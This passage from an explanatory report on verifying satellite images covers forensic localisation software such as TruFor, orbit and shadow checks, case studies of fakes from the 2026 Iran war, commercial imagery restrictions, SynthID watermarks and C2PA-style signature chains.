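In the second stage, another network takes both the photograph and the fingerprint as input and gives every pixel an anomaly value between 0 and 1. It is trained on altered images, each with a mask that marks the changed pixels. The photograph helps because it shows the outlines of objects and survives damage better than the fingerprint does. On undamaged test images, the fingerprint alone gave better anomaly maps than the photograph alone, but the reverse was true after resizing and compression.

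Genuine areas can also look anomalous, so the third stage estimates how far to trust each pixel of the map. Its training target is:

target = (1 − g) × (1 − a) + g × a

Here g is 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for a genuine one, and a is the anomaly value. A genuine pixel with an anomaly value of 0.9 has a target of 0.1, so the software learns to rely less on the map in similar places.

TruFor then combines the two maps into a single score for the image. Averaging the anomaly values would not work because a small alteration barely changes the average. If a 60-by-60-pixel crater scores 0.95 and the rest of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image scores 0.05, the average is 0.053, almost the same as for an untouched image. In a test by Guillaro and colleagues, the average ranked an altered image above a genuine one only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. TruFor's combined score did so more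 than 99% of the time. The researchers advise users to ignore the map when the score indicates a genuine image, because its bright spots are then only random oddities.

### Scoring a map

The F1 score from the previous section also works for pixels. It combines precision, here the share of marked pixels that are altered, with recall, the share of altered pixels that the software marked. Suppose the software marks 4,000 pixels, and 3,000 of them belong to the 3,600-pixel crater. Precision is 0.75, recall is about 0.83 and F1 is about 0.79. Plain accuracy would be useless here because so few pixels changed. A map with no pixels marked would be about 99.7% accurate, but its F1 would be 0.

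The software also needs a threshold, the anomaly value above which it marks a pixel. Researchers often report F1 using the best threshold for each image, which they can find only because they know which pixels were altered. An analyst doesn't know that, so scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are more realistic. Across eight collections of ordinary photographs, TruFor's F1 averaged 0.785 with the best thresholds and 0.696 with the fixed one.

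Sharing an image online weakens the traces that this software detects. On one of those collections, TruFor's fixed-threshold score fell from 0.930 for the original files to 0.685 after they were uploaded to Facebook and 0.465 after they were sent through WhatsApp. Images that reach a newsroom through a messaging app are therefore among the hardest to check this way.

### Tests on satellite images

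To test localisation, researchers need altered satellite images with exact masks, and these were scarce until recently. *Towards a Satellite Image Manipulation and Deepfake Localization Benchmark Dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) describes a small set from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, released in August 2026. It has 30 genuine images and 30 altered ones. Of the altered images, 10 contain a randomly placed square from another image, 10 contain an added object such as a car, swimming pool or helipad, and 10 contain an inpainted part. The team matched the scale of the pasted content to its surroundings and placed the objects by hand.

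Each image has a mask, map coordinates and metadata on how the satellite captured it. For the altered images, the metadata also covers the image that supplied the new content. Researchers could therefore test, for example, whether a splice is harder to find when both images come from the same satellite. With only ten examples of each type, one unusual image can noticeably shift the average. The makers recommend the set for testing software rather than training it.

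The larger FLDCF collection, from 2024, has 8,350 altered images. Its inpainting models mostly tried to restore what had been in randomly chosen areas, so a successful alteration changes almost nothing that matters to a viewer. GDD, the Oak Ridge collection introduced earlier, has 2,410 altered images for localisation, including objects pasted with soft edges. Arndt and colleagues compared three versions of TruFor on both collections, with a fixed threshold:

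| TruFor's training | F1 on FLDCF | F1 on GDD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.486 | 0.620 |
| FLDCF | 0.951 | 0.266 |
| GDD | 0.411 | 0.795 |

After training on FLDCF, TruFor was nearly perfect on similar images but poor on GDD. Training on GDD didn't transfer well to FLDCF either. On each satellite collection, the version trained on ordinary photographs did better than the version trained on the other collection. Satellite training helped only when the alterations in the test resembled those in training.

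According to Yildiz's master's thesis, *Detection of Fake Multispectral Remote Sensing Images Using Spectrum-Based Deep Learning* (2026), copy-move alterations and GAN images leave different kinds of trace, so a model trained on one kind learns features that don't suit the other. Yildiz combined several specialised models and got more balanced results.

### Which alterations are hardest to find

Average scores hide large differences between types of alteration. These are TruFor's F1 scores on GDD before and after training on that collection, again with a fixed threshold:

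| Alteration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Square from another image | 0.823 | 0.867 |
| Object from another image | 0.689 | 0.824 |
| Inpainted part pasted into the original | 0.684 | 0.890 |
| Square copied within the image | 0.731 | 0.802 |
| Object copied within the image | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Whole image regenerated by an inpainting model | 0.354 | 0.747 |

Objects copied within the same image remain the hardest to locate. The copy comes from the same camera and has had the same processing as its surroundings, so it contains little foreign noise. The squares are easier, probably because they have straight, unblended edges. The type of alteration mattered more than its size.

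In a regenerated image, the model has redrawn every pixel, so the whole image may carry the same traces. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (2025) notes that older localisation methods often fail in this case. The GDD mask marks only the area meant to change, so software loses points for marking the rest, although the model redrew that too. TruFor's score of 0.747 after training may partly reflect familiarity with RSPaint, the only inpainting model in the collection. GDD also does not test localisation on unfamiliar sources or alterations, so all the scores in the right-hand column are probably higher than an analyst could expect in practice.

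Newer methods use other clues. *Order within Chaos* (2026) assumes that diffusion models reproduce broad shapes better than fine noise, so the parts they make should have less fine detail than the rest. This clue could mislead in satellite images, where calm water and haze are naturally smooth. *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries* (2026) describes software that drafts a map of the altered area, revises it, and accepts only the changes that traces in the image support. It improved most on AI-generated alterations. Neither method was part of the GDD comparison, which covered only TruFor and MMFusion, a program adapted from TruFor.

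### Clues in other bands

Analysts who have the original satellite file can use clues that a colour picture lacks. Healthy plants, for example, reflect far more near-infrared light than red, and a common vegetation index measures this:

index = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A crop field that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has a normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.8. If someone paints a crater over it in the visible bands only, the red might rise to 20% while the near-infrared stays at 45%, giving an NDVI of about 0.38. Bare soil with 25% near-infrared and 20% red would have an NDVI of about 0.11, so the painted crater would still register as partly covered in plants.

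Clouds offer a different clue. Sentinel-2 records its bands a moment apart, each from a slightly different point on its path. Processing lines up the ground in all the bands, but a cloud is well above the ground and so appears to shift between them, an effect called parallax:

shift = distance the satellite moved × cloud height / (satellite height − cloud height)

If a satellite 800 km up moves 7 km between recording two bands, a cloud 4 km high shifts by about 35 metres between them, or 3.5 pixels in Sentinel-2's sharpest bands. Wind adds a little more. A fake cloud painted in the same place in every band doesn't shift.

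Serfaty, Bammey and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Forged Sentinel-2 Images Through Parallax-Based Cloud Analysis*, proposed a check based on this effect after existing forensic software failed to detect the clouds they had added. Clouds are a good disguise because viewers expect them in satellite images, and one of the MH17 pictures almost certainly had an edited or added cloud. The check can't find fake buildings because they are too low to shift noticeably.

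*Fighting misinformation in satellite imagery*, Serfaty's thesis summary, reports that tools designed for photographs missed even simple alterations in Sentinel-2 images, which lack JPEG traces and the marks that ordinary cameras leave when they reconstruct colour. TruFor did better on GDD, perhaps because GDD's three-colour images, some of them JPEGs from Google Earth, are closer to ordinary photographs.

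Serfaty also looked for traces of the Sentinel-2 sensor. He found recurring dark lines that follow the layout of its detectors, and a stable pattern caused by small differences in the detectors' sensitivity. The pattern is weaker than in consumer cameras, but he considers it steady enough to help identify the source of an image and find alterations. Abady and colleagues describe a related method that estimates which satellite took each patch of a greyscale image and marks patches that don't fit the rest. The method would work poorly on a splice between two images from the same satellite.

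Some methods for multispectral images still classify only whole images. In *A One-Class Classifier for the Detection of GAN Manipulated Multi-Spectral Satellite Images*, Abady, Dimitri and Barni (2024) trained a network to compress and rebuild genuine Sentinel-2 images, so that a large reconstruction error would suggest a fake. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real images, the network detected all the GAN images when it used the blue and red bands. A conventional detector trained on real and fake images detected 72%.

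### Radar images

Radar images need their own tools because their processing is so different. *Amplitude SAR Imagery Splicing Localization* (2022) (SAR stands for synthetic aperture radar) uses a network that extracts a fingerprint of the processing each part of an image has undergone, much like TruFor's first stage. A second step converts the fingerprint into a mask. The score is the overlap between the marked and altered areas:

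overlap = pixels both marked and altered / pixels marked, altered or both

The method averaged 0.674, which for a single image equals an F1 of about 0.81. Because it detects differences in processing, it would probably struggle with an unedited patch from the same radar product, just as TruFor struggles with objects copied within a colour image.

Fingerprints like these are also hard to explain to a court, which needs to know why software marked a particular area. *Interpretability of Deep High-Frequency Residuals* (2025) addresses this problem for spliced radar images.

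A radar satellite records the strength of each echo and its phase, meaning where the returning wave is in its cycle. Abady and colleagues noted in 2022 that generators concentrated on strength, so a fake might lack a plausible phase. But none of the twelve forensic methods in their review used phase, and many of the radar products that people download and share contain only strength.

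## Checking an image against orbits, shadows and other satellites

Forensic software looks for traces in the pixels, but compression and blur can erase them. An investigator can also check the claims made about a satellite image: who published it, which place it shows and when a satellite recorded it. Most of these checks work even on a screenshot. Luke Fischer, co-founder of the image marketplace SkyFi, said in Debra Werner's May 2026 SpaceNews article *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* that the task is now "verifying the pipeline" rather than believing the pixel. The checks are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, and an image that fails an early one seldom needs the rest.

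### The publisher and the base image

The investigator starts by looking for the original publisher. A genuine sharp image nearly always carries the name of a supplier such as Airbus, Planet or Vantor (formerly Maxar), according to *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), advice from the Australian reseller Soar Atlas. If a supplier is named, the investigator can look for the image on its site or ask its press office. The metadata that suppliers deliver with an image also records each step from order to delivery. Stephen Wood, who runs Vantor's News Bureau, told Werner that when this record is intact, nobody outside the company can have touched the image, though this applies only to the file Vantor delivered, not to a copy on X.

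Investigators can also check an image against what is known about its named supplier. On 28 February 2026 an X account under the name of the Chinese firm MizarVision posted a colour image of a ship burning at Iran's Konarak naval base. It closely resembled an image that Vantor had released earlier that day from its WorldView-1 satellite, which records only in black and white. Wood concluded that someone had added the colour with an AI program. Werner attributes the post to MizarVision itself, but that may be wrong because, as described earlier, the company had disowned X accounts in its name.

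The next step is to look for a base image, an older picture that someone altered or relabelled. A reverse image search finds earlier copies online, and Google Earth's archive shows the same place on past dates. Fact-checkers exposed the fake radar image from Bahrain this way. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no base image exists, because many images in suppliers' catalogues never appear on the open web.

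The search can also reveal that a genuine image has the wrong date. In late September 2026, viral posts and news articles announced that Google had updated its satellite images of Gaza, which showed whole neighbourhoods flattened. Godin (2026) reported in *Viral Google Maps Images Shared Widely This Week Show Gaza Ruins* that the images weren't entirely new, and Bellingcat obtained more recent ones. The destruction was real, but anyone who thought the images showed the latest view would have misdated it.

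### The place

To identify the place, the investigator compares features that are hard to move, such as coastlines, runways and the outlines of buildings. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact did this with a picture said to show a wrecked American base. According to its article *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, the real base is far larger, and nothing there matched the buildings in the picture. Full Fact also found no match at other American bases in Kuwait, including Camp Arifjan and Camp Buehring. It needed to check these because the picture could have been a genuine image of another base with the wrong label.

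If an image's layout doesn't match the place named in its caption, the caption is wrong about the place. A matching layout is much weaker evidence that the image is authentic, because a forger who alters a real image or generates one from a street map will get the layout right.

### The orbit

If the caption names a satellite and a time, the investigator can check whether the satellite was in range of the place shown. The orbit data usually come from a two-line element set, two rows of numbers that describe an orbit at one moment, including its tilt, its shape and the number of circuits per day. Free software uses these numbers to compute where the satellite was at other times. The results become less accurate over days as the thin upper air slows the satellite, so the element set should date from close to the time in the caption.

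A satellite can't photograph anything beyond its horizon:

farthest visible distance = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

A satellite 500 kilometres up has a horizon about 2,450 kilometres away along the ground, but a camera that can tilt 45 degrees reaches only about 520 kilometres from the point directly below the satellite. That point moves at about 7 kilometres per second, so the camera has about two and a half minutes to photograph a town on its path. Ten minutes after passing over the town, the satellite is about 4,200 kilometres away, and the town is beyond its horizon. Someone who invents a capture time for a particular satellite will therefore usually get it wrong.

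A mismatch proves that the named satellite did not take the picture at the stated time. Before calling the image fake, the investigator should rule out a simple mistake, such as writing local time as universal time, which is three hours behind in Qatar. A match shows only that the satellite could have taken the picture. If the caption names only the company, a match means little. Planet's public orbital feed listed 97 satellites in September 2026 (Litwintschik, 2026, *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*), so one may well have been in range.

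The best-known use of the test identified a satellite that the US government had not named. On 30 August 2019 President Trump tweeted a picture of a burnt launch pad at Iran's Imam Khomeini Space Centre. The picture was so sharp that Melissa Hanham, an expert on satellite images, at first did not believe a satellite had taken it, according to Boise State Public Radio (2019). The satellite tracker Marco Langbroek calculated that the viewpoint matched the position of USA 224, a classified American satellite that had passed near the site at 2:14 p.m. local time. He and another researcher, Christiaan Triebert, also used the shadows of the towers around the pad to estimate when the picture was taken.

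Janes, which publishes defence intelligence, reported that the shadows put the time between 09:00 and 10:00 GMT on 29 August. Iranian clocks were four and a half hours ahead of GMT that summer, so USA 224 passed at 09:44 GMT, within that hour. Three years later a declassified document confirmed that the picture came from a spy satellite (Michigan Public, 2022). The case also shows that one of Soar Atlas's tips, treating unusually fine detail as a sign of fakery, can mislead, because this picture was genuine and had more detail than experts expected.

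### Scale and shadows

The scale check needs only an object of known size. The investigator measures a tank or runway on a map, divides by the pixel size and compares the result with the image. Shadows take more work but can also test the date and time:

shadow length = height / tan(Sun's angle above the horizon)

A storage tank 15 metres tall under a Sun 40 degrees above the horizon casts a shadow of 15 / 0.839, or about 17.9 metres. At 0.5 metres per pixel, that is 36 pixels. The Sun's angle follows from the place, date and time:

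sin(Sun's angle) = sin(latitude) × sin(d) + cos(latitude) × cos(d) × cos(t)

Here d is the latitude where the Sun is directly overhead that day, which ranges from 23.4 degrees north in June to 23.4 degrees south in December. The angle t is 15 degrees for each hour before or after solar noon.

Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas port, is at about 25.9 degrees north. At the March equinox d is zero, so the Sun is 40 degrees above the horizon about three hours before and three hours after solar noon. At noon it is 64 degrees up, and the tank's shadow is only 7.3 metres long, or 15 pixels. If a caption gives noon and the shadow measures 36 pixels, something is wrong. A two-pixel error in measuring the shadow would shift the estimated time by less than ten minutes, so it couldn't explain a three-hour gap.

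A shadow's direction matters as much as its length. In March the morning shadow points roughly west-north-west and the afternoon shadow east-north-east. All the shadows in an image should be almost parallel, and a thick column of smoke should cast a shadow too.

A mismatch proves that the picture does not show that place at that time. It doesn't prove that AI was involved, because an old photograph with a new date would also produce one. At Ras Laffan the tank's noon shadow is about 17 metres long in December and less than a metre in June, so a summer picture can't pass for a winter one. But the Sun follows nearly the same path every year, so a picture from the previous March would have the right shadows. An altered image also keeps its real shadows outside the altered part.

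### Other satellites, radar and the ground

The strongest test is a genuine image of the same place from about the same time, because it doesn't depend on the suspect file. Vantor exposed the fake pictures of Niamey airport this way. Its GeoEye-1 satellite had photographed the airport on 29 January 2026, the day of the attack, and Wood told Werner that the picture in news reports showed the wrong airport.

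The same comparison can show that an image from an unreliable source is genuine. Iran released satellite images that appeared to document more than a hundred strikes on American and allied sites. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), Washington Post reporters overlaid them on the latest sharp Planet images they could get and on coarser European ones, and the comparisons suggested that Iran's images were authentic. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that newer Planet images would have given them full confidence. In a separate search of older Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images did not show.

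Radar helps when smoke, cloud or darkness hides the ground. It doesn't record smoke, so a radar image can't reveal whether a plume is fake, but it can show whether the tanks underneath have changed since the last pass. Bellingcat ran a tool on data from Sentinel-1, the European radar satellites, to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. Free European images are too coarse for fine checks, however. The sharpest Sentinel-2 pixels are 10 metres wide, so the tank's 17.9-metre shadow would span less than two of them.

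Ground footage adds a side view. Journalists investigating Israeli strikes on oil depots in Tehran for New Lines Magazine combined social media footage with data from weather and science satellites to model how the smoke moved. Michigan Public (2026) reported that such footage was scarce because Iran had imposed a strict internet blackout.

### The fakes of Ras Laffan

In March 2026 Iranian missiles struck Qatar's gas facilities, and images of the supposed damage spread on X. One was the fake with MizarVision's logo described earlier, a heavily filtered black-and-white view of the Ras Laffan refinery. Checking the publisher would have been enough to reject it. DW found that the account dated from January, gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland" and used stolen logos, while the real company doesn't post on X. MizarVision was still a clever choice of name. The real firm had published images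 of American military activity, and in May the United States sanctioned it and two other Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran, according to CJR.

Checking only the location would have been misleading, because DW found the same arrangement of oil tanks on Google Earth. The picture showed the stated place, but the forger had added the cloned smoke plumes. Smoke from real fires at separate tanks would differ, because the fires start at different moments and burn different amounts of fuel. Wind could make the plumes lean the same way but not give them the same outline.

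The other checks would have added little. DW doesn't report that the post named a satellite or a time of capture, and the orbit test needs both. The tanks' shadows would have been those in the original photograph, so they could at best have revealed that the base image was old. A second satellite would have shown real damage in the area, since the missiles did strike, but that wouldn't have made this picture genuine.

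Another post included a colour image that supposedly showed burning oil fields in Qatar. The image still had the visible watermark of Google's Gemini in the corner, and the fire and smoke didn't look as they would from orbit at that scale. DW found several recent reposts with a reverse image search. It thinks this fake was also built on a real satellite image.

### What forgers can match

Planet's orbital feed and calculators for the Sun's position are open to anyone, so a careful forger can attach a time when the named satellite really was overhead and choose a base image with suitable shadows. Fischer expects AI to be a net benefit because software can now check a scene against orbital data. That will catch careless forgers, but careful ones can run the same check before they publish. Forgers can't control what other satellites recorded, so access to those images is important.

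### Restrictions on wartime images

On 2 March 2026 CNN published satellite images of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Four days later Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. According to CJR, Planet extended the delay to fourteen days within a week and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began withholding images of the region indefinitely, including those from early March onward, and said it would make exceptions for urgent needs or the public interest. It told customers that the US government had asked all suppliers to do this voluntarily.

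Planet's reason was that Iran might use the images to target allied forces and civilians. Vantor also cited the protection of allied forces and civilians, but said it made its own decisions without orders from any government. According to SpaceWar, Vantor's controls can limit who may order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where allied forces operate. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Vantor said it would not delay the images it gives journalists through its News Bureau, but that it has never given them images of American or allied forces. The bureau was therefore little help to anyone checking a fake image of an American base.

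Journalists objected that the delay covered the period when they most needed the images. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while accounts of it still conflict. Even Planet's first four-day hold was longer than that. Reporters had used early satellite images and video to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school in Minab, which Trump denied. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion as the reporters, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

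Sam Lair, the researcher who had identified damage to the radar in Qatar, accepted that an enemy shouldn't get targeting data from commercial images. But he thought a two-week delay solved that problem, and suspected that the indefinite block had more to do with avoiding embarrassing revelations. His argument is strongest for ships, aircraft and troops, which move. A two-week-old image of a radar building, which doesn't move, could still help an enemy decide whether to strike it again. But CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American supplier, and Iran plainly had its own. The block may therefore have hindered journalists far more than it hindered Iran.

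American companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites, and the licence lets the government order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power, called shutter control. In a 2020 change to the law, it promised to keep any such limit to the smallest area and shortest time possible. It isn't clear that this promise applies to voluntary requests, because they don't invoke the power. Planet also has a commercial reason to agree to such requests, since defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of its business.

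Planet restored access in early July, days before the United States resumed its attacks on Iran, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November the restrictions were back in the news, and Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described them as covering wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to plan regulation of the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same areas.

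Journalists who turned to free European images faced a shorter delay. On 26 May the United States asked the European Union to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the region for 24 hours, and the Council of the European Union (2026) granted the request in July. The EU declared the decision void two weeks after publishing it, but the delay continued. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found another, unannounced delay that had begun on 28 March and covered all of Gaza. An EU spokesperson said this delay was unrelated to events there and was meant to reduce threats from the wider war. A satellite photographed Hebron on 26 October, the month Israeli forces demolished homes there, but the western half of the image did not appear until the next day.

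A day's delay is tolerable when writing a history of the war, but it is a long time when countering a rumour. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that "misinformation travels further and faster than any sort of correction". He also expects governments to dismiss genuine satellite images as fake more often. As long as suppliers withhold their images, outsiders have few ways to prove such a government wrong.

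## Watermarks, signatures and labelling laws

Watermarks and digital signatures could help outsiders judge an image when they have no second satellite image to compare it with. A company that generates images can add a watermark, a signal that software can recognise later as good evidence that AI was involved. A satellite operator can sign its genuine images, which gives anyone good evidence of who published a file and whether someone has changed it since. An image with neither could be real or fake, and most war pictures on social media probably have neither.

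### How SynthID hides a signal

Google had put its invisible watermark, SynthID, in more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026).

A simpler watermark shows why software can find a signal that people can't see. Suppose a program adds 1 to the brightness of half the pixels in an image and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret pattern. On a scale from 0 to 255, nobody will notice. A program that knows the pattern then adds up the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts those that should be darker. The scene's own variation mostly cancels out, while the tiny changes accumulate:

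signal strength = change per pixel × √(number of pixels) / random variation per pixel

If the random variation is 20 brightness levels, an image of 512 by 512 pixels gives a strength of about 26. An unmarked image would reach a strength of 3.1 by chance about one time in a thousand. Cropping the image to a sixteenth of its area reduces the strength to 6.4, which the program can still detect if it can line up the pattern. A generated crater of 60 by 60 pixels pasted into a real image has a strength of only 3, so a program with a threshold of 3.1 would miss it slightly more than half the time.

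SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain. An encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and a decoder scores any picture for signs of those changes. Engineers train the two together to minimise:

loss = errors on marked images after damage + errors on unmarked images after damage

The networks are trained on pictures with damage such as cropping, compression and photo filters, so they learn a signal that survives it. A limit on how much the encoder may change the picture keeps the signal invisible. The signal also depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy to another. The encoder runs after the generator has finished, so Google can use it with any of its models.

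The decoder's score still has to become an answer. The software compares it with the scores of many unmarked test images:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (number of unmarked images + 1)

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score as high as the suspect one, p is 0.0005, so an unmarked image would rarely score so high. The software also checks how often marked images score as low as the suspect one, and it can return no verdict when the two comparisons are inconclusive.

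In Google's tests, the decoder found 99.98% of marked images after ordinary changes while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unmarked ones. After the harshest combinations of changes, it found 98.06%. The tests used 10,000 ordinary photographs and a version of SynthID that Google supplies to partners. Satellite images could be harder. Gowal and colleagues list nearly uniform pictures among the difficult cases and suggest leaving some of them unmarked, and desert, calm sea and unbroken cloud all look nearly uniform from above.

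At those rates, a watermark check is far more useful than the detectors described earlier, provided the fakes carry the mark. If Google's models made all 100 fakes among the same 10,000 satellite images, the check would find practically all of them and wrongly flag about 10 real images. About 91% of the images it flagged would be fake, compared with 9% for the DINOv3 classifier. But if Google's models made only 25 of the fakes, the check would miss the other 75, and a clean result would lower the chance that an image is fake only from 1% to about 0.75%.

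### Google's claim about its Google Earth images

When critics attacked the image generator that Google briefly added to Google Earth, the company answered that every picture carried a SynthID watermark. Users could check a picture with its Gemini chatbot or Lens, its image search tool. The Dutch researcher Henk van Ess ran his own fakes through a Google tool called VerifyAI, which found no watermark, according to Deepfake Watch. BBC Verify tricked Gemini into calling its fakes real. The detection company Hive rated one of the pictures 1% likely to be AI-generated, although the score was labelled as a video result and the generator made still images.

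Korda wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that researchers had "quickly" disproved Google's claim. They showed that the check could fail, but nobody has published how often or why. Screenshots are one plausible cause, since users couldn't download their pictures and most copies in circulation would have been screenshots. On its help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Google advises people to crop screenshots tightly and not to upload several images at once. It also warns that a small edit may carry no detectable watermark. But if the software marked the whole picture, a screenshot alone shouldn't have made the watermark undetectable, because it survived cropping and compression so well in Google's own tests.

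A known fault in Gemini is a less likely cause. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when someone uploaded two files in the same chat, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file for the second. In a chat that started with an unmarked picture, it therefore missed the watermark in a video that certainly had one. On 16 July, two weeks before the Google Earth launch, Google told Schenk that it had fixed the fault, and his own tests supported this.

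Other checks have gone wrong. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a picture that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that Google's AI had altered the picture, but the third time it said that Google's AI had not. According to Full Fact (2026), Google updated its detector in October after the tool flagged five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. These five cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

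The check has also exposed fake images in the news. Fact-checkers found a SynthID watermark in the fake view of the Fifth Fleet headquarters and in a false picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch* recounts that after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, journalists used SynthID to expose false pictures hours before the White House released a real one.

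Google's help page overstates the tool's reliability when it tells users that if the tool finds no watermark, Google's AI didn't make the picture. Van Ess's fakes came from Google's AI, but anyone who followed that advice would have concluded that they didn't. A detected watermark can also mislead. If a photographer uses Google's AI to remove a lens flare from a real picture of a bombed hospital, the edited picture may carry a watermark, which gives officials an excuse to dismiss it.

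Gemini allows only about ten image checks a day and recognises only Google's own watermarks. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google is now opening a separate detector to everyone. It also covers content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, so people don't have to guess which company's tool to try. Korda thought hardly any casual viewer would check, though, so a social media platform would reach far more people by checking every upload.

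### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. A common one, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit number, and changing a single pixel in an image changes about half of those bits. Two different files could have the same hash, but the chance of this happening by accident is 1 in 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

A hash on its own doesn't stop a forger, who can alter an image and publish the new hash beside it. A digital signature ties the hash to a secret number, called a private key, that only the publisher has. RSA, an older signature method, shows the principle with very small numbers:

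signature = remainder of hash^7 divided by 33

check = remainder of signature^3 divided by 33

The publisher keeps the number 7 secret and announces 3 and 33. If an image's hash is 4, the publisher computes 4^7, which is 16,384. The remainder when this is divided by 33 is 16, which is the signature. A reader computes 16^3, which is 4,096, and divides it by 33 to get a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone alters the image and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. A forger needs the 7 to sign the altered image. Anyone could work that out from 3 and 33, but real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody has a practical way to work out the secret number from them on an ordinary computer.

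The check proves only that whoever holds the private key signed this exact file. A reader also needs to know whose key it is, so an organisation called a certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and signs a statement linking that identity to the public key.

### One image, from ground station to newspaper

Suppose a satellite photographs the gas port of Ras Laffan and a newspaper prints the picture. Almost every step in between changes the file, so one signature can't cover them all. Each organisation has to sign its own version and record which version it started from.

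| Stage | Change to the file | Signer | Contents of the signed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | None yet | Ground station | Hash of the raw data, satellite, time of capture |
| Correction | New light values and positions | Supplier | Hash of the raw data, processing steps, hash of the corrected file |
| Preview | Three bands combined into a colour picture | Supplier | Hash of the corrected file, hash of the preview |
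| Publication | Crop, arrows, smaller size | Newspaper | Hash of the preview, edits made, hash of the published picture |

A reader's software computes the hash of the published picture and compares it with the newspaper's record. It then checks that each record's starting hash matches the final hash in the record before it, and that all the signatures are valid. If all these checks pass, the reader knows that the picture hasn't changed since the newspaper signed it and that the supplier signed an image from the stated satellite and time.

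The reader still has to trust the newspaper about the last stage. The signatures prove that the newspaper claimed to have cropped a certain preview and added arrows, but not that it did nothing else. The reader has only the result, so to check this, someone must get the preview from the supplier and compare the two pictures. The chain mainly helps by identifying which preview to ask for and who is responsible for each change.

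If the chain of signatures starts at the ground station, an intruder there could change the data before anyone signs it, and the false version would then carry a valid signature. Signing the data on board the satellite would close that gap, but engineers would have to install the key before launch and protect it for years without physical access to the hardware.

### What breaks the chain

A hash can't measure how much a file has changed. Brightening one pixel and adding a missile launcher both produce a completely different hash, so the check fails the same way for both. If a reader crops the newspaper's picture with software that doesn't update the record, the old record no longer matches the file. According to Google's help page, Gemini then reports the credentials as invalid, which readers could easily mistake for proof of forgery.

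Publishers can sign an image in a way that lets people check some crops of it. They divide an image of, for example, 4,096 by 4,096 pixels into 256 square tiles and hash each one. They then hash these hashes in pairs, repeat this until one hash remains, and sign it. Anyone with a whole tile needs only eight other hashes to connect it to the signed one. The method fails if a crop cuts through a tile or someone shrinks the picture, because the tiles no longer contain the same pixels.

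Reprocessing makes images harder to authenticate even when everyone involved is honest. When ESA changed its Sentinel-2 calculations in January 2022, the same raw data gave different values and therefore a different hash. Correcting an image for haze also creates a new file. Each new version needs its own signed record, and the chain of records breaks if anyone processes the image without the signing software.

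Like other metadata, a signed record inside a file doesn't survive a screenshot and may not survive an upload. Gowal and colleagues note that people often strip metadata by accident and can easily do so on purpose. Software may keep a copy of the record on a server, but Gemini doesn't read such remote records. A watermark stays in the pixels when someone takes a screenshot, so a publisher could use one to point software back to a signed record, although the watermark would slightly change the values that scientists measure.

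### Content Credentials and SITH

The best-known system for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), launched in 2021, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Intel and the BBC. Its records are called Content Credentials, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how they work. A camera, program or publisher makes statements about a file, called assertions, such as the camera model, the location or the use of generative AI. The software combines the assertions into a claim, ties it to the file with a hash and signs it. The reader's software then checks trust lists to decide whether to accept the certificate behind the signature. The record normally travels inside the file.

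ESA is supporting *SITH* (Satellite Image Authenticity), a system that would let suppliers, processors and customers confirm each step and trace a product back to its origin. Software would connect to an online service that holds the trace. SITH's signatures rely on hash functions alone, without private keys. ESA expects this design to be easier to integrate and to withstand future quantum computers. A large quantum computer could work out the private key in the RSA example from the public numbers, but would have far less effect on a good hash function.

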